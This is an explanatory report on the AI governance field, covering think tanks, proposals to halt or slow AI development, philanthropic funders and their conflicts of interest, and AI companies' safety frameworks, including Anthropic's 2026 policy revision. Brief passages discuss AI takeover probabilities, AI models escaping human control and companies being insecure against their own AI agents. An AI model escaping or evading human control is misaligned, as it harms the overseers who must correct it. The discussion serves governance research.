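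The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2000, spent most of its history on the theory of safe AI. It set up its Technical Governance Team after its leaders became pessimistic about safety research succeeding in time. MIRI's *AI governance to avoid extinction* compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. The team favours building an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, and later using it to halt development of the most advanced AI. Few other groups study in detail how such a halt could work.

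Angus Mercer co-founded the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, to help the government prepare for extreme risks from AI, biology and other sources. Most ministries deal with emergencies in their own field, so a danger that spans several can go unnoticed. In 2024 CLTR proposed that the British government collect reports of AI incidents, because individual regulators might otherwise miss them.

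RAND is a large American think tank that has advised the military since the 1940s. Its work on AI expanded after Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, became its president in 2022. It has the technical and security staff that small nonprofits lack. In 2024 its researchers published a scale of five security levels for protecting AI models from theft by attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable states. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would reach the third level, which protects against criminal gangs and disloyal staff, by mid-2026. Kokotajlo and his colleagues doubt that OpenAI or Anthropic has reached that level, because neither is yet secure against its own AI agents.

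Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts in 2014 to collect evidence about the future of AI. It is best known for surveying people who publish at leading AI conferences. Most of them do not work on long-term risk, so the surveys avoid some of the bias of asking only AI governance specialists. Dafoe used the first survey, from 2016, in his research agenda.

In the 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers replied, about 15% of those invited. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The previous year's forecast had put that date at 2060. But when AI Impacts asked about machines replacing people in every occupation, the date was 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two answers are hard to reconcile, which supports Dafoe's doubts about such forecasts. The survey is better evidence of widespread concern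 than of when machines will reach these abilities. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

### Whether to halt, slow down or prepare

MIRI's team wants governments to stop dangerous progress towards superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues draft a treaty that would let people keep using today's safe systems. They admit that it would give up America's lead in AI, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and impose costs on industry, but believe that racing would be worse. Critics complain that the treaty leaves unclear how the halt would end.

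The AI Futures Project also wants a deal between the United States and China, but one that lets AI advance. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a second scenario describing what it thinks governments should do. In this "Plan A", superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The two countries hold back software improvements from about 2030 but continue to build more chips. The group thinks larger systems with readable reasoning will be easier to make safe than smaller systems that think in ways people cannot follow.

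In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson objects that the extra chips would be like dry wood piled near a fire. Under the plan, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster (5 × 5). If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster, and a process that would have taken a year could be over in a day.

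To prevent cheating, Plan A has the United States put most of its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, while China puts its own in Canada. Davidson doubts that either side would carry out the threat. If America cheated and China bombed the American data centres, China would lose its own too. It would probably also have to accept the destruction of factories and robots, so that neither country could quickly rebuild. If a government hesitated for a few days, it might act too late.

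How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of an AI takeover is 2% if the deal holds, 10% with no deal and 50% if the deal collapses. The deal is then worthwhile only if its chance of collapsing is below about 17%. If the risk is instead 90% with no deal and 95% after a collapse, the deal is worthwhile as long as its chance of collapsing is below about 95%. People who agree about how fragile the deal would be can therefore still disagree about whether to sign it.

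Davidson would rather limit the number of chips and let software improve slowly. One drawback is that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. He is unsure which approach is safer, and he remains sympathetic to Plan A but worries that it would help China catch up. MIRI's team and the AI Futures Project agree with each other more than with people who reject a planned slowdown. Séb Krier argues that Plan A leaves too little room for trial and error. The AI Futures Project replies in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that he has its position backwards.

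LawAI recommends "radical optionality", which means giving governments the information, staff and legal powers to act quickly once they know more. This is easier to support than a halt or a ten-year delay, because officials do not have to agree about superintelligence before they hire experts or plan for an emergency. But they must still decide which options to protect. As Davidson points out, a country that limits its chips now can build more later, but it will be very reluctant to destroy data centres it has already built.

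## Who pays: Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and other funders

Most of the philanthropic money in this field comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had founded in 2007. Open Philanthropy's staff investigate possible grants and recommend them, and Good Ventures usually pays.

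In November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving and began to put more effort into advising other donors. It turned its focus areas into funds, so a donor can support work on AI without also supporting, say, global health. It accepts that donors may therefore divide their money between causes differently than its staff would. Coefficient Giving said it expected to continue all the work Good Ventures had been funding, and that Good Ventures planned to give more. The old name had also led some journalists to think the organisation was part of OpenAI.

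Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest compiled in mid-2026, estimates how much of this went to AI safety and compares that amount with other funders' giving. Its figures cover technical research as well as governance.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
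| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million |

Coefficient Giving provided about 74% of the 2025 total in this table, but is expected to provide only 56% of the 2026 total. Many of the numbers are guesses. For example, Longview's recorded total rose from $89 million to $266 million in the first half of 2026, and the 2026 forecast doubles that increase. The figure for Coefficient Giving leaves out unpublished grants but includes a fund that also covers risks other than AI.

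### From an application to a grant

Until 25 January 2026 anybody could ask Coefficient Giving for money for AI governance through an open call. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* named six subjects:

- technical tools for governance, such as ways to test models or protect them from theft
- government policies, in enough detail for officials to debate them
- rules that AI companies could adopt or that governments could impose on them
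- international cooperation
- law, including liability and antitrust
- strategy and threat modelling, including forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive.

A small think tank seeking $500,000 a year to study who should pay when an AI agent causes a disaster would first have sent an expression of interest, a form meant to take no more than an hour. Staff aimed to reply within three weeks and usually within one. They looked mainly for a plausible way the work could reduce the risk of catastrophe, a record of similar projects, and good judgement under uncertainty. The call excluded work without major relevance to global catastrophic risk, such as a study only of refunds for faulty chatbots.

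If staff approved the form, the think tank would spend another two to six hours on a full proposal. Staff would then decide, again within about three weeks, whether to investigate. An investigator would discuss the plan with the applicants, consider what could go wrong and whether the costs were reasonable, and help them settle the budget. The money might come from Good Ventures or from one of more than 20 other donors who had asked to hear about such opportunities.

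Coefficient Giving's first grant to an organisation was usually between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years, so that it could see some results before offering more. Applicants for general support, which recipients may spend as they see fit, had to meet a higher standard and propose work similar to what they had already done well. Coefficient Giving also discouraged proposals for new organisations with several broad aims. These rules limit the damage from a bad choice, but they favour people who already have a record and institutional backing. FHI would have struggled to meet them in 2005, when it had very broad aims and no record.

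Staff judged each application as a whole, without a formula. Open Philanthropy had used a "100x bar" for the benefit of each dollar in other fields, but said in its winter 2020–21 statement that it was still deciding what threshold to use for longtermist grants. The grant investigator's judgement matters much more for these grants than for grants to malaria charities, which can estimate how many lives they save, because nobody can observe how much a paper on liability has reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

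When it closed the call, Coefficient Giving said it expected to give more to AI governance in 2026, but wanted its staff to spend more of their time finding important gaps and people who could fill them. In its winter 2020–21 statement, Open Philanthropy had already cited limited staff time as one reason why spending on AI governance varied so much from year to year.

A funder that searches for projects can start something nobody has proposed, but may miss good ideas its staff have not had. EA Funds, which runs several smaller funds for the effective altruism movement, expects many of its best grants to go to projects it would not have known to ask for. Coefficient Giving has not ruled out further calls for proposals, but without them, someone its staff don't know who has an unusual idea depends more on being noticed by the right person.

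### What the groups received

Open Philanthropy published many of its grants, so its role is easier to measure than that of most funders. It lists eight grants to FHI and, up to February 2025, ten to GovAI. The table also includes its grants to CSET and Rethink Priorities, which appear on individual pages such as Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*.

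| Group | Purpose | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | General support | $1,995,425 | March 2017 |
| FHI | Work on global catastrophic risks | $12,250,810 | July 2018 |
| FHI | Programme for young researchers | $1,586,224 | May 2020 |
| FHI | Programmes for young researchers | $3,121,861 | 2021 |
| FHI | Four smaller grants | $1,484,915 | Various |
| GovAI | General support | $450,000 | 2020 |
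| GovAI | Building the field | $2,537,600 | Probably December 2021 |
| GovAI | General support | $3,000,000 | 2023 |
| GovAI | General support (three grants) | $3,500,000 | 2024 |
| GovAI | General support and building the field | $3,436,820 | February 2025 |
| GovAI | A workshop and a research assistant | $69,732 | Various |
| CSET | Launch | $55,000,000 | January 2019 |
| CSET | General support | $8,000,000 | January 2021 |
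| CSET | General support | $38,920,000 | August 2021 |
| Rethink Priorities | Contract for AI governance research | $612,185 | July 2021 |
| Rethink Priorities | More AI governance research | $2,728,319 | 2022 |
| Rethink Priorities | All programmes, including IAPS | $2,100,000 | January 2024 |

These grants total about $141 million, 72% of which went to CSET. The 2018 figure for FHI is what Open Philanthropy had committed. The offer was for up to £13.4 million, but about 30% of that depended on FHI hiring more people, which Oxford later prevented. GovAI's total of $13 million is too low because some early money for Dafoe's work went to Yale University and FHI.

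GovAI spent about $18 million in 2024 and 2025 together, according to its accounts. This funder's grants from 2024 and February 2025 total $6.9 million, or roughly 39% of that spending. If GovAI also spent the 2023 grant in those two years, the share was about 55%. The true share could be higher still, because the list of grants stops in February 2025, or lower, because GovAI may have saved some of the money for later. GovAI also names the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview among its 2025 donors.

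Open Philanthropy was a client of Rethink Priorities as well as a donor. It said it hoped the research it commissioned in 2021 would help it decide which AI policy work to fund. It also continued to fund AI governance at Oxford after GovAI left, and lists $5.4 million for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative.

CSET has found other donors. It lists Google's charitable arm and Craig Falls as giving at least $1 million each in 2025. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and three foundations each gave between $100,000 and $999,999. Apple, Nvidia and Richard Danzig, who wrote *Technology Roulette*, each gave much less.

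The list gives ranges for the gifts, which total at least $2.4 million. CSET's three grants from Open Philanthropy had averaged about $14.6 million a year, so unless the largest gifts were far above $1 million, CSET must have used savings or other income in 2025. Some of its new donors have a direct interest in its research. For example, Nvidia, which gave less than $15,000, sells the chips whose export CSET studies.

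### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 and mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER. It made 89 grants in 2025. Other donors have used it too. In 2021 the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb funded a grant of about $17,000 to GovAI, according to Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI*. Another charity received the money on behalf of GovAI, which was still part of Oxford.

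SFF uses a method it calls the S-process. Several recommenders study the applications, and each states how valuable the first dollars to a group would be and how quickly that value falls as the grant grows. The donor decides how much money each recommender may direct. A computer program then simulates the recommenders taking turns, each giving a small sum to the group where they think it would do the most good, considering what the others have already given.

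The scores in this example are invented. The first number is the value of a group's first $100,000, and the second is the value of its next $100,000.

| | Recommender A | Recommender B |
|---|---|---|
| Group X | 10, then 4 | 0, then 0 |
| Group Y | 8, then 3 | 9, then 6 |
| Group Z | 2, then 1 | 7, then 5 |

Suppose each recommender may direct $200,000. A goes first and gives $100,000 to X, and B gives $100,000 to Y. A would have funded Y next, but Y already has its first $100,000. A values a second $100,000 for Y at 3 and a second for X at 4, so A gives to X again. B values a first $100,000 for Z at 7 and a second for Y at 6, so B gives to Z. X ends up with $200,000, and Y and Z with $100,000 each.

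A committee that averaged the scores would have given Y $200,000 and X $100,000. The S-process gives more than averaging would to a project with one strong supporter, even if another recommender thinks it is worthless. This is useful when nobody knows which approach to AI will work. But the process is vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse, because in this simple version the other recommenders cannot stop a grant to a harmful project by scoring it at zero.

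Recommenders could also gain by understating how much they value a grant. If B claims that the first $100,000 for Y is worth only 6, B funds Z first and leaves A to pay for Y. B can then give Y its second $100,000. X loses half its money, although A values it as highly as before. A donor who suspects this can give B less to direct next time.

Tallinn says publicly that he wants to support restrictions on AI, including certificates for data centres, speed limits and off-switches, as well as beneficial uses such as medical technology. In 2026 Oliver Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, which uses the same method but aims to take less of everyone's time and to run four rounds a year. Its first funders include Tallinn and Moskovitz.

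### Large donors' advisers and small grants

Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded Longview Philanthropy in 2018 to advise wealthy people on their giving. Longview designs a plan for each major donor and recommends grants. It also runs funds whose money its staff can allocate, including one for advanced AI. It directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice as much as in 2024. Coefficient Giving also advises donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna on grants, so a group that applies to several funders may reach some of the same donors through more than one of them.

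Coefficient Giving wants other funders to handle projects that need less than $200,000 a year. Investigating a small grant can take nearly as long as a large one. Manifund, a platform where individual grantmakers make their own decisions in public, made 234 grants in 2025, slightly more than Coefficient Giving's 226. The average grant was about $26,000 at Manifund and $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving.

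For years the Long-Term Future Fund, which pooled donations from many people, was the best-known source of small grants. From 2017 it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, averaging about $42,000. It gave some organisations their first funding. EA Funds closed it in 2026 because its identity depended heavily on the people who ran it, and replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund.

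The new fund has a full-time team and focuses on technical AI safety and AI governance. Its grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000 and rarely more than $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. Most of the grants will probably achieve little, but EA Funds expects a few great successes to justify the rest. A first grant of $25,000 can decide whether somebody leaves a secure job to test an idea, and large funders can't support an organisation until it exists.

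But the fund started with only about $1 million, enough for about 23 grants of the old fund's average size if none of it went on the team's salaries. EA Funds is raising more, and promises quarterly reports on what it supports and why. These should make it easier to check whether small grants produce lasting organisations.

### The collapse of FTX

In 2022 the field briefly seemed likely to gain a second funder of Open Philanthropy's size. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, set up the FTX Future Fund that February to support work on the long-term future. Nick Beckstead, who had handled Open Philanthropy's large grant to FHI, led the fund, which promised more than $100 million within months.

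FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Some groups had hired people or signed leases because of those promises. Others had already received money and did not know whether they could keep it, because American law can let a bankrupt company's creditors recover earlier payments.

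A group's finances could change quickly. Suppose a group spends $100,000 a month and has $600,000 in the bank, half of it from FTX, and FTX has promised another $1.2 million. The group appears to have enough money for 18 months, but if the promise fails and FTX's creditors ask for the $300,000 it already paid, the group has enough for only three months.

Effective Ventures, then GovAI's fiscal sponsor, agreed to pay FTX's creditors about $26.8 million, the amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. It also decided to turn its projects into separate organisations, and GovAI became one in 2024.

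Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost funding in the collapse to apply for help, but it paused most new commitments to longtermist work for a while and raised its standard for grants. Demand for its money had grown just as the other large source of funding disappeared. The collapse therefore made the field more dependent on Good Ventures. Groups with several donors or a year's reserves had more time to adjust.

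### Investments, family ties and a board seat

In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI already had much larger pledges. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to matter more than the money, because it would gain some influence over how OpenAI handled safety. In its winter 2020–21 statement, Open Philanthropy guessed that 35–90% of the grant, or $10.5–27 million, supported AI governance. Even the low estimate is several times its first general grant to FHI in 2017.

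When it published the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. The Amodeis later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, where Daniela, now Karnofsky's wife, is president. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. By 2025 he had left Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic.

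Several funders of AI risk research invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, in May 2021. Tallinn led the round, and Moskovitz, Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research took part. The center, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures, supports the Center on Long-Term Risk. FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022. These donors had a financial interest in a company that the groups they support often advise or criticise.

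Readers can use the disclosures to see where bias might arise, but not to establish whether it did. It is also unclear which research findings would help an investor in Anthropic. Strict safety rules would raise the company's costs, but they might hurt less careful competitors more. Tallinn, who has invested in Anthropic, still supports speed limits and off-switches for AI, which would probably restrict the company and go against its commercial interest. The conflict of interest would be sharper if an investor were asked to fund research into Anthropic's own safety failures, because good research might lose the investor money.

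According to press reports in 2025, Moskovitz had moved much of his Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle, so he would not profit personally from those shares. But there would be more to give away if the shares rose, so future grants could still depend on Anthropic's success.

### New money from AI companies

That dependence may soon become much greater. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, points out that the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $220 billion in May 2026. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company generously matches employees' donations. Ransohoff estimates that money from AI companies could add $37–100 billion a year to planned giving.

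The estimate is very uncertain. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* notes that nobody can be sure the founders and employees will keep their pledges. They could also put the money into donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but can hold the money for years before a charity receives it. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, one contributor says that even rich people have tended to give away about 1–1.5% of their wealth a year, whereas Ransohoff assumes closer to 10%. At 1.5%, her range would fall to roughly $6–15 billion. The same contributor thinks the estimate could also be far too low.

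Only part of this money would go to AI strategy. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give $1 billion to all its causes in 2026, including life sciences, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* guesses that a quarter will go to AI safety. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the team responsible for that funding. The foundation's wealth is largely shares in OpenAI, so a group that accepts a grant would be taking money tied to one of the companies the group studies.

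EA Funds worries that the field has too few organisations to use so much money well. The $1 billion that Coefficient Giving may spend on AI safety in 2026 would fund about 84 groups with GovAI's 2025 budget, and AI governance has far fewer groups than that. Technical research can use some of the money, because experiments on large models are expensive. A strategy group mainly needs experienced people, who may take years to train. If donors wait for the new fortunes before supporting new groups, much of the money could arrive before anybody is ready to spend it.

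## How the groups work with AI companies' governance teams

An AI company's governance team works on policy, safety rules and the social effects of the company's models. Outside researchers want to reach these teams because only the companies know how an unreleased model performed in tests and who can overrule a decision to release it.

### What the teams do

Much of their work concerns safety frameworks, in which a company publishes rules on which model capabilities are dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. By October 2025, 13 organisations had one, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues report in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025).

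Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about developing and releasing models, checks major contracts against the policy and handles reports of violations. The officer and the chief executive decide whether the company has assessed its models' risks adequately. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The board and the trust have to approve the assessment only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

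OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has a similar structure. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews test results and recommends safeguards, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Allan Dafoe, who founded GovAI, directs work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind ("frontier" models are the most capable ones). This work includes the company's framework and research on testing for dangerous abilities.

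At all three companies, governance staff can write rules and prepare evidence, but executives usually make the final decision, so a researcher who convinces the governance team may not change what the company does. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who could veto a release.

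### Staff who moved in both directions

Several of the field's best-known researchers have worked on both sides.

| Person | Research group | AI company | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Founded and led GovAI | Google DeepMind, since 2021 | Still there |
| Jade Leung | Helped to lead GovAI | OpenAI, until 2023 | British government |
| Miles Brundage | FHI | OpenAI, 2018 to October 2024 | Founded a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies |
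| Cullen O'Keefe | Affiliate of FHI and GovAI | OpenAI, until 2024 | LawAI |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI Impacts and CLR | OpenAI, 2022 to April 2024 | AI Futures Project |

Younger researchers also move between these groups and AI companies. GovAI says some of its 2025 fellows went to work at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of its visiting researchers moved to Microsoft in 2025. Jonas Freund (formerly Schuett), who leads GovAI's work on risk management, was once an intern on Google DeepMind's public policy team.

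Dafoe stayed on GovAI's board until 2024, so for about three years a Google DeepMind employee helped to oversee a group that studied the company. GovAI gained an adviser who knew how a leading AI company worked, but its researchers also had a reason to hesitate before criticising that company.

Hiring can bring a group's ideas into a company. Before he joined OpenAI, O'Keefe worked with Dafoe, Leung and others on the "windfall clause", a promise by AI companies to share their profits widely if these ever became enormous. But it is hard to know how much a hire changes what a company does. A new member of a governance team may persuade executives to be more careful, or may mainly help explain decisions the company would have made anyway. The people who left OpenAI disagreed about this. Brundage thought he could do more from outside but remained on good terms with the company, whereas Kokotajlo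 said he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly.

### Two joint papers

In February 2017 FHI and CSER held a workshop in Oxford for researchers from universities, companies and campaign groups. A year later, 26 authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Brundage, then at FHI, and Shahar Avin of CSER led the work. Their co-authors included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who were at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, as well as people from the Center for a New American Security and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights.

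*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* argued that AI could make existing attacks cheaper, make new ones possible and change who carries them out. For example, a criminal can write only so many convincing personal messages in a day to trick people into revealing passwords. Software that writes the messages removes this limit, so the criminal can also target people who would not have been worth the effort before.

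*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, and that researchers consider misuse when choosing what to work on. It also suggested that developers assess the risks of some results before publishing them, and sometimes share them only with selected people. This went against the custom in AI research of publishing everything.

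In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, citing the risk of misuse. It then released larger versions in stages over about nine months. Miles Brundage, by then at OpenAI, and Jack Clark helped write the company's report on the staged release. The ideas in "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" had clearly reached OpenAI, though partly because some of its authors worked there. Many AI researchers thought the precaution excessive, and when OpenAI released the full model, it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

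The second paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), had 24 authors, led by Markus Anderljung of GovAI. They included Leung, O'Keefe and Brundage from OpenAI; Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho from Google DeepMind; Eric Horvitz from Microsoft; Avin from CSER; and Jess Whittlestone from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Several of the company authors had come from the research groups they were writing with.

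The authors gave three reasons why ordinary product rules might not work for the most capable models. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, it is hard to stop people from misusing a model once it is available, and copies can spread quickly through theft or open publication. The paper proposed that governments:

- set up a process for agreeing safety standards
- require developers to register and to report information about their models
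- make companies comply, for instance by giving a regulator powers of enforcement or by requiring a licence.

One paper suggested that, until governments had worked out detailed standards, developers should assess risks before releasing a model, let outsiders examine it, use the results to decide whether to release it, and keep watching for new dangers afterwards.

The programmer Jeremy Howard answered in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that controlling how models are developed would concentrate power in the few companies able to comply. He wanted governments to regulate how people use AI instead. The paper he was answering had already warned that companies might capture the regulator or that licences might protect them from competition. GovAI's researchers have since acknowledged another criticism, that the term "frontier AI" promotes a particular view of the world.

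It is also hard to say who influenced whom. Two months before the paper appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that he favoured licences for powerful models. The company's employees were therefore helping to write an academic case for something their employer had already asked for. Altman's support doesn't show that the proposal was self-serving, because a licence would bring disadvantages as well as advantages for OpenAI.

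### GovAI's advice on safety frameworks

Governance teams also ask for advice. GovAI says that in 2025 it gave companies feedback on their frameworks and received a growing number of requests for expert input. It does not publish this feedback, so its research papers are the best guide to what it recommends.

One main concern is how much risk a company should accept. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish three kinds of limit. They would use a compute threshold only to select models for closer examination, because computation is a poor guide to danger. A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A risk threshold directly sets how likely and how severe a harm is allowed to be.

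Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. American aviation officials want the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing to be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British regulators consider the risk to a member of the public from a nuclear plant unacceptable if the annual chance of death is above one in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million.

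AI companies can't yet estimate risk nearly as well. Suppose a company may not raise the annual chance of a large epidemic by more than 0.6 percentage points, a limit invented for this example. Luca Righetti's median estimates for a hypothetical AI system imply a rise of 0.85 points, so the company would have to add safeguards. It would not have to if it used his reviewers' median estimates, which imply a rise of 0.5 points. A company could therefore choose the experts whose estimates let it avoid adding safeguards.

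Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend both kinds of limit. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would exceed that level, and base most of its decisions on those capabilities. This would make it harder for the company to see a model's test results and then invent a reason to release it. Somebody still has to decide how much benefit justifies a given risk, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more right to do so than companies.

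Outsiders also need to know whether a company follows its own rules. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an independent reviewer could check this. The team included Brundage, Christoph Winter of LawAI and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge.

In the least demanding version, an accounting firm would read documents such as organisation charts, and the company would announce only that a review had taken place. In the most thorough version, specialists would join the accountants each year, interview staff and inspect the company's technical systems. The company would publish a summary and delay certain work until it complied in the most important areas.

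Reviewers may learn things that executives don't know, because employees sometimes tell an auditor about problems they have kept from their managers. But giving reviewers access also creates a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, and they suggest recording which files a reviewer opens and limiting each reviewer's access. A more basic limitation is that such a review checks only whether a company keeps its promises, so a company that has promised very little can pass easily.

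### Lowering safeguards because a competitor has

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues criticised a practice they had found in the frameworks of at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The companies compare the risk from their own models with the risk from competitors' models. If a rival has released a similar model with weaker safeguards, a company may decide to weaken its own safeguards, because anyone who wants to do harm can use the rival's model anyway.

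OpenAI allows itself to make this change only if it rigorously confirms the facts, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces it publicly and remains more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind removed one such passage in September 2025 but kept others.

A company can use the argument honestly only if it knows what its rival's model can do, how good the rival's safeguards are and whether total risk would stay the same. Companies struggle to assess capabilities and safeguards even for their own models. Whether total risk stays the same depends on the kind of harm. A terrorist may not know which model is the most helpful, or may get more from two models than from either alone. If one chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a second that does the same exposes more people to it. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping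 human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%.

Small increases in risk can also add up. As an invented example, suppose 13 companies in turn each accept a 5% increase in the total risk. Each can call its own contribution small, but together they raise the risk by 89% (1.05¹³ ≈ 1.89). Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

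### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Four months later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy. The new one dropped the company's commitment to stop developing and releasing models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic (2026) explained that parts of the old approach had worked. It had pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with biological weapons, and other companies had adopted similar frameworks. But the capability thresholds were more ambiguous than expected. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

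Its main argument was that if Anthropic paused and others did not, the least careful developers would set the pace. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Comparing the new policy with GovAI's advice gives a rough test of GovAI's influence.

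| GovAI's advice | Anthropic's policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Decide how much risk is acceptable, and use that to set capability thresholds (2024) | Reports on overall risk every three to six months, but no numerical limit |
| Have outsiders check compliance (2025) | A review of the main procedures about once a year |
| Be wary of lowering safeguards to match competitors (2025) | Many of the stronger safeguards now depend on what competitors do |

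Anthropic had already promised a compliance review before Homewood and colleagues published their paper, and it did not mention GovAI when it announced the new policy. The first two rows therefore may not show that GovAI influenced Anthropic. GovAI may have improved details in private, but outsiders can't check this. On the most important question, Anthropic did the opposite of what the paper recommended.

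Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe. The second condition is hard to meet because it applies to every relevant competitor. If each of five rivals had an independent 80% chance of being careful enough, the chance that all five were would be only about 33%. One careless company could therefore release Anthropic from the promise, the problem Williams and colleagues had warned about.

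Even so, GovAI researchers Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that their first reaction to the change was "rather negative", but that they came to see it fairly favourably after studying it. The old pledge had been weaker than it looked, since a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had never thought the company was likely to pause, and they considered admitting this better than keeping a promise it would not honour. They add that the new risk reports also cover some models that the company uses only internally.

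They still had serious criticisms. Anthropic sets its own safety goals and judges its own progress, and its policy requires outside review of its risk reports only in rare cases. It no longer commits to protecting against theft by foreign states, and instead recommends this protection for the whole industry. It also raised the threshold at which a model's ability to do AI research triggers new duties. The old policy required a written safety case once a model could do a junior researcher's job, while the new threshold is a model that could fit two years of progress into one. They write that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the problem of competition, it should campaign harder for regulation.

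The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some have concluded that companies' safety commitments are worthless. Williams and Freund's defence is reasonable about what the pledge legally required, but Anthropic had benefited from letting people think the pledge was firmer than it was. The company has since revised the policy three more times, most recently on 26 May 2026.

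### Board seats and the crisis at OpenAI

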